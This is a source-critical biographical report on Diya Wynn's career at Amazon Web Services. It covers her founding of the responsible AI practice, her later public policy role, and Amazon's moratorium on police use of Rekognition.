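# Diya Wynn: career and role in responsible AI at Amazon Web Services

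## Education and work before responsible AI

Diya Wynn is an American technologist who founded the team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that advises customers on using artificial intelligence responsibly. She now works on AI in the company's public policy group. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents computing power, software and AI services to other organisations. Responsible AI means designing, building and using AI in ways that keep its benefits and reduce its risks, such as unfair or unreliable results. For example, a photo service that recognises light-skinned faces well but dark-skinned faces badly would fail this standard.

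Tech Brew's interview *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023) introduced Wynn as the person in charge of responsible AI at one of the biggest cloud providers. In *Responsible AI for the greater good* (2024), a profile AWS wrote for its own website, she said that more than 100,000 customers used its artificial intelligence and machine learning services. Those customers build their own products on the services, so the advice AWS gives them affects systems well outside Amazon.

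Wynn came to responsible AI from outside AI research. Her published biographies describe work in start-ups, consulting and IT operations, followed by a job helping large organisations move to the cloud. That job appears to have been in Professional Services, the AWS consulting arm. Consulting firms organise themselves into practices, which are teams that sell or give advice on one subject. In *AWS and the Journey to Responsible AI with Diya Wynn*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud recorded in late 2022, Wynn described a practice as essentially a department and said there could as easily be one for financial services as for responsible AI.

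### Speaker biographies as evidence

Nearly everything public about Wynn's life before 2020 comes from speaker biographies published by conferences and nonprofits. The speaker usually supplies the text, and the host has little reason to check it and often leaves it online for years without a date. NCWIT, an American organisation that promotes women in computing, calls her "Dina" in a photo caption on its page *Diya K. Wynn*, which suggests that these biographies are only lightly edited.

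These biographies are fairly reliable about the job Wynn held when she wrote them, because colleagues would easily spot a false claim about a current employer. They are much less reliable on dates and on anything that sounds like praise. Repeated claims also add less support than one might expect, because the same text is reused. MIT Technology Review's *Diya Wynn*, The Winters Group's *Diya Wynn* and the podcast all use almost the same long sentence about her 25 years of scaling products and transforming operations.

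The Tulane School of Professional Advancement's *Diya Wynn* is undated and can mislead readers. It describes her as "currently the Global Readiness Lead for Migrations & Modernization" at AWS, a job she left about six years ago. Two awards it mentions help date it. It calls her a finalist for Advocate of the Year at the Women in IT Awards, and Information Age's *Women in IT Awards New York 2020 shortlist announced* lists her for a ceremony planned for 25 March 2020. It also says she had "recently" won an Inclusion Ambassador Award, which RVATech, a technology association in Richmond, Virginia, dates to February 2020. She or someone at AWS therefore probably wrote the biography in February or March 2020. It could have been a little later, since people often leave the word "finalist" in a biography after the awards are over.

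### Childhood and studies

At a three-day event in October 2021, Wynn described how she got her start in computing. The organisers published the transcript as DataEthics4All's *Accelerating AI Adoption*. She grew up in a family of girls in the South Bronx, in New York City. Nobody in her family worked in technology, and the working women she was used to seeing were teachers or perhaps nurses. In third grade she got a computer, which she called the catalyst for wanting to go into the field.

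She told the story to persuade her listeners that early exposure to technology matters, and it rests on her memory alone. It predates her work on AI, though. The biography from early 2020, when she worked on cloud migration, already traces her interest in technology to third grade. The later *Diya Wynn*, from Ragan Training, a company that trains communications staff, mentions her childhood only in the phrase "from the Bronx to the boardroom".

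Wynn went to high school at Suffield Academy, a private school in Connecticut. The evidence is slight but clear enough, since Tulane School of Professional Advancement lists her as a class agent for Suffield, a volunteer who keeps former classmates in touch with the school. Her biographies don't explain how she came from the South Bronx to study in Connecticut.

She then studied computer science at Spelman College, a historically Black college for women in Atlanta, and the management of technology at New York University. The second subject lies between engineering and business, and covers how organisations choose, develop and run their technology. Her biographies use only the word "studied" for both institutions, which could mean a completed degree, a certificate or a few courses. They therefore do not establish that she has a master's degree or an MBA, although universities often teach the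 management of technology at master's level. There is slightly more evidence for a Spelman degree, because she is a lifetime member of the college's alumnae association and has led the association's Southern Maryland chapter.

The studies listed in Wynn's biographies changed as her work changed. In early 2020 the list ended with special event management at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. Later biographies replaced that entry with MIT's Sloan School of Management and what they call "Harvard University Professional School". These two first appear in *Diya K. Wynn*, a text by the women's leadership organisation GenWNow from when Wynn had the title of machine learning ethicist, and later versions give the subject as AI and ethics. GenWNow's more recent *Diya Wynn* describes the MIT and Harvard studies as executive programs, which are short courses for working people. The simplest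 reading is that she took them around 2020 as she moved into the new field, though she may have taken them earlier and seen no reason to list them until then.

### Work before Amazon

None of these biographies gives a year for Wynn's first job. In early 2020 she had 25 years of experience in technology, which suggests she started around 1995. DataEthics4All gave the same figure in October 2021, which would mean 1996. The figure looks rounded, so the true year could easily be two or three years earlier or later.

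Later biographies don't help with this calculation because the number of years they give stopped increasing. Ragan Training, where she has been a speaker since 2025, still lists "over 25 years". Counting back from 2025 gives 2000, which is probably five years too late.

According to NCWIT, she spent the first 15 years of her career in early-stage companies, in consulting, and in roles that involved scaling products for acquisition, which means building up their users and operations enough to attract a larger company as a buyer. Counting from 1995, this period lasted until about 2010.

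This is more precise than the older wording, in which she had worked in technology for 25 years "in early and growth-stage companies". That cannot be literally true, because she had by then spent several of those years at AWS, which was not a start-up. The biographies do not identify the companies, the products or the buyers, so readers cannot tell from them whether any of the acquisitions went through.

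It is also unclear when Wynn did her consulting work. NCWIT places it within the first 15 years. According to the more recent GenWNow biography, she worked with start-ups and also "held key consulting roles advising on enterprise transformation", which suggests work for large organisations. Some of that consulting may therefore date from after 2010, in the roughly seven years before she joined AWS, about which very little is public. She probably lived in or near Laurel, Maryland, for part of that time, because by early 2020 she had served six consecutive years there as a mayoral appointee in environmental affairs. That civic post would have been unpaid or part-time, so it doesn't show who employed her.

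The only clue to an employer is a Pathfinder Award from Sungard Availability Services, a company that sold disaster recovery and computer hosting to other businesses. The award is listed in Wynn's older GenWNow biography. She may well have worked at Sungard, since firms mostly give such awards to their own staff, and its business would fit the "deep understanding of Operations, IT Service Management and delivery" that she claimed in early 2020. (IT service management is the routine work of handling faults, controlling changes, and keeping corporate systems running to an agreed standard.) But companies also honour partners, customers and guest speakers, and the biography gives no year for the award and no reason beyond her leadership. Her public biographies don't confirm that she worked at Sungard, so it should not be included in her employment history.

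### Cloud migration at AWS

Wynn joined AWS in 2017, according to an article in *Essence*, an American magazine for Black women. AWS paid for the article but had no obvious motive to misstate her starting date. Ropes & Gray's *International IP Summit Biographies*, prepared for a law firm's conference in 2023, says she had been at AWS for six years, which agrees with that date. Both figures probably come from Wynn herself.

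Essence reported that Wynn had held various roles since joining AWS. The only one before 2020 with a known title is Global Readiness Lead for Migrations & Modernization. Migration means moving software and data from a company's own machines to ones it rents from a cloud provider, and modernization means rebuilding the software to make better use of the cloud. Readiness comes before both, and AWS's guide *Evaluating migration readiness* (2019), from the time Wynn was in this line of work, describes a readiness assessment as a way to find out how far along an organisation is. A company with poorly documented old systems, or staff who have never run anything in the cloud, has work to do before it moves.

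These projects can be very large. AWS gives the example of Carrier Global, a maker of heating and refrigeration equipment, which wanted to move 4,000 workloads (applications and the computing resources they need) out of its own data centres in 36 months and asked Professional Services to lead the effort. There is no sign that Wynn worked on this project. Her own biography describes the job only as working with a global team so that enterprise customers would get the value and transformation they expected. It names no customers and gives no measure of results, so how well she did the job is unknown.

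She was also speaking and giving training abroad by then. Her biography from early 2020 lists Canada, Britain, Ukraine, China, Germany, Australia and Denmark, and the World Economic Forum's *Diya Wynn* describes her as the first African-American presenter at IT Weekend, a Ukrainian technology conference, in 2018. At AWS she started an affinity group (a network for employees who share a background or interest) for women in Professional Services, which is the main reason to think her migration job was in that division.

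Wynn was still working on cloud transformation projects around 2019, when, according to the company's profile of her, she began to think about how AWS could guide customers in their use of AI. In her 2021 talk she said that responsible AI required a new operating model, meaning the arrangement of people, process and technology an organisation uses to do a kind of work. IT consultants have long used those three terms to plan migrations, so her approach may reflect her earlier work, though she did not make that connection in the talk. She traced her interest in AI to a worry about how to prepare her two sons for the future.

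### Job titles from 2017 to 2026

After 2020 her titles changed often, and the sources overlap. RVATech calls her the "first AI/ML Ethicist" at AWS, while the older GenWNow biography calls her Principal Machine Learning Ethicist. These are probably two names for the same job, since both texts mention a United Nations event in 2020 and describe similar duties. Her biography is the only source for the claim that she was the first.

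Some sources also still use her old titles. In August 2026 the World Economic Forum still listed her as Senior Practice Manager, although AWS had been calling her Responsible AI Lead since at least February 2024. The most recent changes are harder to sort out. *Diya Wynn*, from the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, gives her title as "Principal, Responsible AI Lead". Amazon uses "principal" as a grade for senior staff, so she could have been a principal by rank and the responsible AI lead by function. MENA Tech's *Responsible AI is everybody’s job*, an interview at the AWS conference re:Invent in 2025, gives only "responsible AI lead", while Ragan Training lists her in public policy. Ragan's "speaker since 2025" dates her first appearance there, but the title beside it could be newer, so it does not establish even the year she changed jobs.

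| Date | Title at AWS | Source | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to about 2019 | Various roles, titles unknown | Essence | Year of arrival agrees with a 2023 biography |
| About February or March 2020 | Global Readiness Lead for Migrations & Modernization | Tulane School of Professional Advancement | Undated; inferred from two prizes |
| Late 2020 or soon after | AI/ML Ethicist | RVATech | Undated; written after the 2020 United Nations event |
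| Late 2020 or 2021 | Principal Machine Learning Ethicist | GenWNow | Undated; probably before October 2021 |
| October 2021 | Senior Practice Manager | DataEthics4All | Date of the talk |
| March 2023 | Senior Practice Manager in Responsible AI, Machine Learning Solutions Lab | Screaming in the Cloud | Publication date; recorded in late 2022 |
| February 2024 | Responsible AI Lead | AWS | Publication date |
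| 2023 or later | Principal, Responsible AI Lead | ASU+GSV Summit | Undated; mentions prizes from 2023 |
| Re:Invent 2025 | Responsible AI Lead | MENA Tech | Date of the interview |
| 2025 or 2026 | Principal, Responsible AI, Public Policy | Ragan Training | Undated; speaker there since 2025 |

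## Founding the customer practice at AWS

Wynn began looking at where technology was heading because she worried about her sons' future. She told AWS, for its 2024 profile of her, that three trends dominated the discussion around 2019: big data, AI and robotics, and virtual and augmented reality. As she researched them, she noticed a lack of diverse voices among the people shaping these technologies, which she thought could lead to unfair systems. She also saw an opportunity to change this.

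Amazon employees of any rank can put an idea to leadership in a proposal, which the company calls a narrative. Wynn proposed a consulting practice on responsible AI and, as she told Essence, made the case to the leaders of Professional Services in 2020. They approved and funded it.

The practice most likely began between the spring and the end of 2020. Wynn's biography from about February or March 2020 still lists her migration job, and The AI Economy (2024), a technology newsletter, reported in May 2024 that she had set up AWS's first responsible AI practice four years earlier. AWS has not disclosed the practice's budget or headcount, though by October 2021 Wynn was describing a global team.

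Most of this is known only from Wynn. AWS wrote one of the accounts and paid for another, and the rest are her own talks and interviews. The approval is easy to believe because she soon had a new title and a team, but it is harder to judge how strong her case was or who else worked on it.

### Customer demand and her own motive

In Essence, Wynn emphasized customers when explaining the founding, and said she had told the leadership about a growing need for support in "tech ethics". She gave more detail on Screaming in the Cloud, where she said customers wanted to know what other companies were doing and whether there were tools to reduce bias. Privacy and security often came up first. AWS surveyed its customer-facing staff about what customers were asking so that it could design a service to match. She gave no date for the survey, but it was probably preparation for the proposal.

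The survey was second-hand evidence, since employees were reporting what they had heard from customers. Wynn didn't say how many employees had heard customers' questions or how often, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence was. AWS does not appear to have published the results.

In her 2021 talk and the AWS profile, she started instead with her sons, and in the profile she also mentioned the missing voices. This is compatible with the first explanation, because her sons were why she took up the subject, while customer need is why a consulting division would pay for it. The setting also affected her answers, since Corey Quinn, host of Screaming in the Cloud, had asked her what customers were asking for that led to the creation of her group.

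The level of demand in 2020 is somewhat uncertain. Quinn joked about a customer whose app turned out to be biased against Canadians, and Wynn agreed that customers weren't asking the question in that way. She added that part of her job was to see what customers would need before they did. She probably had the idea first and then looked for evidence that customers would want it. That is a normal way to start a business, but it means customers probably did not ask for the practice in the form it took.

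### How the practice worked

One of the team's first tasks was to define a process it could repeat with every customer. This was presumably AWS Ratio, the framework Wynn presented in October 2021. Her World Economic Forum biography traces Ratio to her leadership of the team and describes it as a consistent way to guide customers through the areas that need attention.

Wynn said in the talk, which DataEthics4All published, that Ratio had seven pillars. She did not name them, and no public source that names them was found. The four-part strategy she gave The AI Economy in 2024 is a separate list that covers Amazon's company-wide approach to responsible AI. She also spoke of "stages" in Ratio, each of which raises questions that help the customer find and address gaps and risks. It is unclear whether the stages and the pillars are the same.

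The aim was to give the customer a new operating model of people, process and technology. The people include everyone who affects the system, from those who label the training data to the data scientists who train the model, and each needs to know what they are responsible for. On process, Wynn told Tech Brew in September 2023 that a team should decide early in the design what "fair" means for its product, and later test whether the product meets that definition. Usually this means checking that the system performs equally well for different groups, though the groups that matter depend on the use. The technology includes SageMaker Clarify, an AWS tool that tests for bias in data and in models already in use.

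The team offered customers help from discovery, when consultants find out what the customer wants to build and what could go wrong, to production, when real people are using the system.

This example, including its numbers, is invented to show how these parts fit together. It is based on Wynn's general description because the pillars are unknown. A chain of clinics wants a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that it can double-book those slots.

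During discovery, the consultants ask who the model could harm. A patient it wrongly flags may arrive to find someone else in the slot and have to wait. People who depend on buses have missed more appointments in the past, so the model may flag them too often. Before anyone builds the model, the clinics therefore require that, among patients who do turn up, the share wrongly flagged must not differ between districts by more than three percentage points.

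The data scientists then train the model and test it on 1,000 patients from each of two districts, all of whom kept their appointments. It wrongly flags 80 patients (8%) in the district with good transport and 190 (19%) in the other. The gap is 11 points, so the model fails. The team could look for better data. The clinics could also stop double-booking, and instead send flagged patients a reminder and offer them a lift. The model would still make the same errors, but they would be nearly harmless. Once the system is in production, a named manager checks the two rates every month and has the authority to switch it off.

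In this example, only the training and the test need a data scientist. Managers and clinic staff make the other decisions, which is why an operating model covers more than technology.

### Customers and results

In an interview for a second Tech Brew article (November 2023), Wynn described three kinds of company that take up responsible AI. Some want to do right from the start because trust is already part of their business mission. Others have faced public criticism over an AI system and want to stay out of the news. A third group sees the need but hesitates, and may act only when regulation forces it to. These groups are her impression from talking to customers, and she gave no numbers. She said her point about regulation did not come from the survey she was discussing.

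In the September interview, Wynn briefly described work with two customers. An insurance company already knew its data was biased when it came to AWS, which puts it in the first group. Wynn's team created a training programme to help its staff recognise the bias and build AI that reduced it. A cosmetics company wanted to use computer vision, which is software that interprets images, to recommend products during the pandemic, when people had stopped going to shops. The team advised it on handling feedback and on making the system work for everyone it wanted to serve, which presumably meant every skin tone. This company doesn't fit any of the three groups very well, since it seems to have come for a sales tool.

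Wynn named neither company and gave no results, such as whether the insurer's later models were less biased. The public sources reviewed for this report give no customer count, named case study or measured result for the practice, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. The lack of published results doesn't show that the work failed. AWS publishes stories about customers such as Carrier, but a company has much less reason to advertise that its AI was biased than that it moved to the cloud.

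The nearest thing to a measure of the activity of Wynn's team is the AWS profile's "hundreds of conversations" with customers, partners, scientists and academics. The 100,000 customers in the profile, and the "hundreds of thousands" Wynn mentions elsewhere in it, are not her clients.

In 2021 Wynn cited Thorn, which works against child sex trafficking, and the NFL's work on player safety as examples of what AI can do. She did not say that her team had advised either organisation, so they may not have been clients.

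### The Champions programme and Service Cards

A consulting team can talk to only a small share of AWS's customers. Wynn also created the AWS Responsible AI Champions programme, which trains technologists from other parts of the company. People from different disciplines and roles learn about the main issues and AWS's strategy together, then raise these with their teams and customers. According to the AWS profile, the Champions also help customers make decisions about governance and operations, so some appear to do work much like that of Wynn's practice. AWS has not said how many people have taken part.

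Customers can use AWS Service Cards without a consultant. AWS released the first few at its re:Invent conference in late 2022, hours before Wynn recorded Screaming in the Cloud. She compared them to model cards, which describe what a machine learning model is for and how well it performs. One AWS service may use several models, so a card for a single model would leave out too much. A Service Card describes the intended uses and performance of the whole service and gives advice on getting good results.

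The AI Economy reported that Wynn cited Service Cards and SageMaker Clarify as early work that her team had "helped bring to life", though she did not invent the cards. On the podcast she placed AWS's tools on the "product side" of the company and said that the teams behind the services had to test their models and understand their data before a card could appear.

She told Tech Brew that AWS wanted "no statistical difference" in a service's output across groups. This standard is weaker than it sounds unless the tests are large. Suppose a service makes errors for 2% of one group and 4% of another. In a test with 200 people from each group, that is 4 errors against 8, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 from each, it is 100 against 200, which chance can't plausibly explain. A customer reading a card should therefore check the size of the test as well as the result.

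### The figures behind the case

In her 2021 talk, Wynn cited a "Gartner study" in which 85% of AI projects "were expected to deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias. The figure comes from a press release in which Gartner (2018), a research and advisory firm, predicted such outcomes "through 2022" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. The release also includes results from a survey of chief information officers, but Gartner did not present the 85% as one of them. Only 4% of those officers had put AI into use, so there was little to measure yet.

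Wynn was more careful than many others because her word "expected" presented the figure as a forecast. Numerous articles turned the prediction into a claim that 85% of AI projects fail, according to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*. Still, the figure was weak support for her argument because it was more than three years old by then, and Gartner's release does not explain how the firm arrived at it or what counts as an erroneous outcome. Nearly every AI system makes some errors, so a loose definition would make the prediction almost certain to come true.

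The late-2023 survey, which AWS commissioned from the research firm Morning Consult, measured what business leaders said about responsible AI. According to AWSInsider's *AWS-Backed Survey Finds Orgs Lagging on 'Responsible AI' Despite Risk* (2023), the respondents were in the United States, and AWS defined responsible AI for the survey as AI that is "fair, accurate, secure, transparent, safe, and inclusive". The table gives the main subjects and answers, but not the exact wording of the questions.

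| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with responsible AI | 77% familiar |
| Whether it will be a business imperative and not just "nice to have" | 59% agreed, 16% disagreed, 24% unsure |
| Planning | About a quarter had begun |
| Dedicated team | 63% had none |
| Spending in 2024 compared with 2023 | 47% expected more, 10% less |
| Training for employees | 39% would offer it, 39% would not |
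| Cost of ignoring responsible AI | 35% said at least $1 million or a threat to the business; 17% said nothing |
| Who is responsible for it | 29% said vendors, 27% businesses using AI, 16% academics and researchers |

Journalists reported some of the answers differently. The technology analyst Kerravala (2023) wrote in *AWS Study Finds Increasing Focus on Responsible AI* that 77% acknowledged the importance of responsible AI. AWSInsider reported that they knew about it, which is a much weaker claim. AWS's own description of responsible AI as a "familiar topic" supports AWSInsider's version. Kerravala also reported that 46% expected their boards to ask for a plan in 2024, while Tech Brew made clear that a similar figure included people whose boards had already asked for one.

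None of these articles gives the number of people surveyed. With a random sample of 500, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way, and with 100 it would be about 10. The difference between 29% and 27% on who is responsible could be due to chance with either sample size. The gap between 47% and 10% on spending would be too large to attribute to chance, even with a sample of 100.

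AWS sells help with responsible AI, so it also had something to gain from the findings. The definition probably pushed up the favourable answers too, since few executives would tell a pollster that fairness and safety don't matter. The answers about what companies had already done are more convincing, as people have less reason to exaggerate how little they have done. They suggest that by late 2023 Wynn's practice could have helped plenty of companies, though they can't show that the same was true in 2020, when she made her proposal.

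### The Responsible AI Lens and the practice today

In November 2025 AWS published a responsible AI "lens", guidance that customers can use by themselves. A lens applies the AWS Well-Architected Framework, a set of best practices for cloud systems, to a particular field. Architects use the framework to judge their systems on security, reliability, cost and three other pillars, according to InfoQ's *AWS Expands Well-Architected Framework with Responsible AI* (2025). AWS presented the responsible AI lens at re:Invent 2025 with updated lenses for machine learning and generative AI, according to its *Architecting for AI excellence*.

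AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) has eight focus areas. They begin with describing the problem and deciding whether it needs AI, and end with monitoring the finished system and eventually retiring it. Each area has questions and best practices for answering them. One of AWS's examples is software that writes descriptions of flats for sale. Its builders should ask whether the text is equally welcoming to every group of buyers, and whether it has leaked private details about past occupants. The Lens does not cover the design of general-purpose models, and AWS tells readers not to use it as a compliance checklist.

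The Lens resembles what is known of Ratio in that both follow a system from design into use and raise questions along the way. Wynn compared her team's approach to Well-Architected in late 2022. She discussed the framework on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI in June 2024, more than a year before the Lens came out.

But many organisations give similar advice, so the resemblance proves little. AWS mentions neither Wynn nor Ratio in the Lens. Rachna Chadha, a principal technologist, and Peter Hallinan, the company's Director of Responsible AI, wrote AWS's announcement. They credited AWS's responsible AI scientists and its solution architects, who help customers design their systems. Wynn's work may have influenced some of these colleagues, but there is no public evidence that she contributed to the Lens.

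Hallinan is the person who most clearly appears to lead responsible AI at AWS now. He holds a doctorate in AI from Harvard and runs an organisation that works on both the science and the practice of responsible AI. He is not necessarily Wynn's successor, because he may have been doing similar work while she ran the customer practice. An undated biography in *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI* already describes him as leading work of this kind, without the title of director.

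Wynn's biography at Ragan Training refers to her customer work in the past tense ("started and led"). At re:Invent 2025, she told MENA Tech that several AWS teams shared the work on responsible AI and that her own role was in public policy. AWS does not appear to have named a new head of the customer practice, and it may have moved the work into other teams.

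## Move to public policy and views on regulation

By December 2025, Wynn had moved from advising customers to working in the AWS public policy group. In *How AWS Is Building Trust Into Responsible AI Adoption* (2025), a Tech Talks Daily podcast episode from re:Invent, the host introduced her as "Principal for Responsible AI and Global AI Public Policy".

She told MENA Tech at the same conference that her group looks at how responsible AI relates to laws and regulations. She said other AWS teams work with developers to evaluate and test systems, while governance staff check that the company complies with new rules. By her description, if AWS built a service that reads job applications, one team would test whether it treats groups of applicants alike, another would check it against hiring law, and Wynn's group would track the laws themselves and perhaps try to influence them. She did not say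 who decides when the teams disagree.

Her views on regulation are known mainly from press interviews with Tech Brew in September 2023 and MENA Tech in 2025. She spoke as an AWS employee in both, and in her 2024 interview with The AI Economy. The interviews are good evidence of her public positions, which probably stay close to the company's, but not of what she argues for inside AWS or whether she has changed any law or product.

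### Contact with legislators

Wynn was dealing with legislators before she had a policy title. According to her 2023 biography for Ropes & Gray, she was meeting legislators and policymakers around the world to influence AI regulation. Other biographies describe different levels of involvement. According to her ASU+GSV Summit biography, she has "provided responsible AI information" to legislators, which could mean only that she sent them a briefing paper. According to her Ragan Training biography, she "engages" with them to help shape coming laws.

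None of these biographies names a legislator, a hearing, a consultation or a law. The meetings probably took place, since AWS is a large supplier with an interest in AI law, but outsiders can't tell whom she met or whether she changed anyone's mind. Many such meetings are private, so the missing names are only weak evidence that she had little influence.

The only legislative event Wynn discussed in these interviews was a forum on AI held in September 2023 by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate. She had a speaking engagement elsewhere and did not attend, but other Amazon representatives did.

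### Views on regulation

When Tech Brew asked about the ideas from Schumer's forum, Wynn called them a good start. She worried that the technology was moving quickly and that much about it was still unknown. She wanted fair laws that did not restrict innovation or access to AI. She expected the first laws to be imperfect, so she thought lawmakers should plan from the outset to revise them, for example through working groups.

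In 2025 Wynn told MENA Tech that regulation would never keep pace with AI, because drafting laws, building consensus and voting take longer than developing software. She was encouraged that many regulators were targeting harms rather than particular models or techniques, and she thought such rules would last longer.

Suppose a law covers hiring software that learns from a company's past hiring decisions. It may not cover an employer who asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, though the chatbot could be just as unfair. A law against automated tools that reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men would cover both tools.

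Wynn did not mention that under this approach someone has to measure the harm, often after people have already lost out on jobs, whereas a regulator can enforce a rule about testing models before anyone uses them. Rules about harms may also suit AWS, since much of the burden would probably fall on the employer using the tool rather than the company renting it out.

She may not have changed her mind between the two interviews, since her answers are compatible and the questions were different. Tech Brew asked about one forum, while MENA Tech asked how regulation could realistically keep up. The law had clearly changed, though. In 2023 she was talking about future legislation, but in 2025 she could point to US state rules on automated hiring decisions and to the European Union's AI Act, which allows fines. She used both to argue that irresponsible AI was becoming more expensive for companies,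 as well as damaging their reputations.

In her 2024 interview with The AI Economy, Wynn discussed how companies should organise responsible AI work, but not what the law should require. Her main point was that responsible AI is everyone's job. She repeated this in 2025, when she also mentioned procurement staff, who need to know what to ask when they buy an AI system.

In 2023 Wynn talked to Tech Brew about testing for equal performance across groups. By 2025 her list of what to test for also included "veracity", meaning that a system's answers are truthful and reliable. This addition fits the spread of chatbots, which can invent facts. She had said in 2023 that generative AI was increasing interest in responsible AI and raising copyright questions, but that AWS's basic message to customers had stayed the same.

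Web and news searches found no public statement by Wynn from 2026. In the three press interviews, she did not discuss catastrophic risk or loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down), so they give no basis for inferring her views on either. Amazon said in September 2026 that AI developers should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but it did not call for a slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

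### Advice to companies

When MENA Tech asked Wynn about the biggest risks in how organisations use AI, "especially regarding deepfakes", she named the belief that responsibility and innovation are opposites and did not discuss deepfakes. She argued that people who think they have to choose will choose speed, which puts customers at risk and loses their trust. She said they may also overlook whole groups their product should serve, because it looks successful in the narrow setting where they tried it. She had told Tech Brew in 2023 that one company's failure also makes people warier of other providers.

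The argument is strongest when one fix makes a product both fairer and more useful. The cosmetics company that Wynn's team advised, for example, can sell to more people if its recommendation tool works on more faces. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't the customer. A police force might be satisfied with face recognition that occasionally flags an innocent person, in which case the supplier has to give up a sale to prevent the harm.

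Wynn gives companies of every size the same three starting points. They should define the principles that matter to them, such as fairness, security and privacy, and decide how to test each one. They need leaders who will fund the work and hold teams accountable for it. They should also teach every team that works with AI what it is responsible for, and give engineers specific practices to follow.

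The right amount of structure depends on how much AI a company uses. Wynn thought a small start-up would be overwhelmed if it tried to copy everything a global company does. She suggested that the risk function, the legal department or a new central team could be in charge.

This advice is close to the operating model from her consulting work, with culture added. She offered no evidence that companies which follow the advice do better.

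### The law enforcement use that AWS declined

When MENA Tech asked where she drew the line, Wynn said that AI being able to do something does not mean it should. She gave the example of a moratorium on certain uses of computer vision in law enforcement. She said AWS had decided that the risk and potential for misuse outweighed the benefits, "so we declined". She did not name the product, but she almost certainly meant Rekognition, Amazon's service for analysing images and comparing faces. Amazon barred police from using it in June 2020.

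"Declined" describes Amazon's actions too generously. By 2018, at least one police customer, a sheriff's department in Oregon, was using Rekognition, and Amazon defended the product against critics before it stopped police use.

One of those critics was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which compared photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to be mismatched, a share that high would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

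But the ACLU used Rekognition's default settings, which accepted weaker matches than the 99% confidence Amazon recommended for police. The test therefore shows what could happen if officers kept the defaults, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if they followed Amazon's recommendation.

In January 2019, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that Amazon's facial analysis software mistook 31.37% of darker-skinned women for men and misidentified the gender of 8.66% of people overall. VentureBeat gave Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women as 1.5%. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii had all improved their software after being publicly named in an earlier audit that did not target Amazon.

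Amazon rejected the findings. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, its general manager of AI, objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not stated their confidence threshold. He also noted that they had tested facial analysis, which estimates features such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which matches one face with another.

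This last objection is valid, because software that gets a woman's gender wrong may still match her face correctly, but it doesn't apply to the ACLU's test, which was of matching. AWS's tests are more relevant. The company found no significant difference in gender classification on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups. It also found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold when it compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images. However, AWS ran these tests itself, and police were free to ignore its recommendation to use the 99% threshold.

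Almost a year and a half later, on 10 June 2020, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using Rekognition for a year. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, placed the decision in the context of nationwide protests over racial injustice and biased policing. Amazon gave a different reason in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, saying it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. The company did not mention bias or conclude that the risks outweighed the benefits.

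Wynn's explanation therefore differs from the one Amazon gave at the time, though both may be true. In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon listed the moratorium among its steps to address potential misuse, which supports her explanation. It also argued against banning facial recognition merely because people might misuse it, and compared the technology to phones and cameras. By "we" Wynn probably means the company, since she was still setting up her own practice in 2020 and there is no sign that she took part in the decision.

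On 18 May 2021, Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" (Rappler, 2021). It would otherwise have ended on 10 June, according to the ACLU (2021), which welcomed the extension but wanted governments to end police use of face recognition from any company. Microsoft went further than Amazon in some ways. In 2022 it began requiring customers to get approval before using its technology to identify faces, and it withdrew emotion and gender detection (Elivanova, 2025, *Privacy in Responsible AI*).

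Amazon's moratorium is also narrower than the announcement suggested. Courthouse News (2020) reported at the time that it was unclear whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, and that Amazon had not answered questions about this. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* later traced the limit to "criminal investigations" through archived copies of the service terms, where it first appeared in the copy from 26 June 2020. A copy from two days earlier did not mention the moratorium, so Amazon may have intended the limit from the start.

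In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found that a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. The FBI planned to search images and videos for items such as weapons, explosives and nudity. The inventory did not mention face recognition, and the FBI declined to comment. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium and pointed out that Rekognition has many functions that don't involve comparing faces. Its published reply did not make clear whether the FBI could use Rekognition to compare faces.

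Under the service terms of 11 May 2026, AWS still bars police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations but lets them use it to find missing people. A separate clause sets conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in such investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency takes any action that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. Sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review, such as a court order, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.

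The moratorium probably bars city police departments from comparing faces in criminal cases, but allows an agency such as the FBI to do so if it meets these conditions. The conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every agency, although AWS may be keeping them for when the moratorium ends or for police outside the United States. Wynn was right to speak of "certain" uses in law enforcement, because AWS has not ruled out all of them.

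## Outreach to underrepresented groups

Wynn worked on inclusion at AWS before she worked on AI. By early 2020, while still in her cloud migration job, she was leading Women in Professional Services, the affinity group she had started. She also advised the Black Employee Network in Professional Services. Her older GenWNow biography describes the two as the first affinity groups at AWS tied to a single business unit.

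She may have helped found the Black Employee Network too. According to the Tulane School of Professional Advancement, in early 2020 she was on a leadership team setting up a new affinity group for "under-represented minorities". This was probably the Black Employee Network, which is named only in a later biography, but the description could also fit a broader group.

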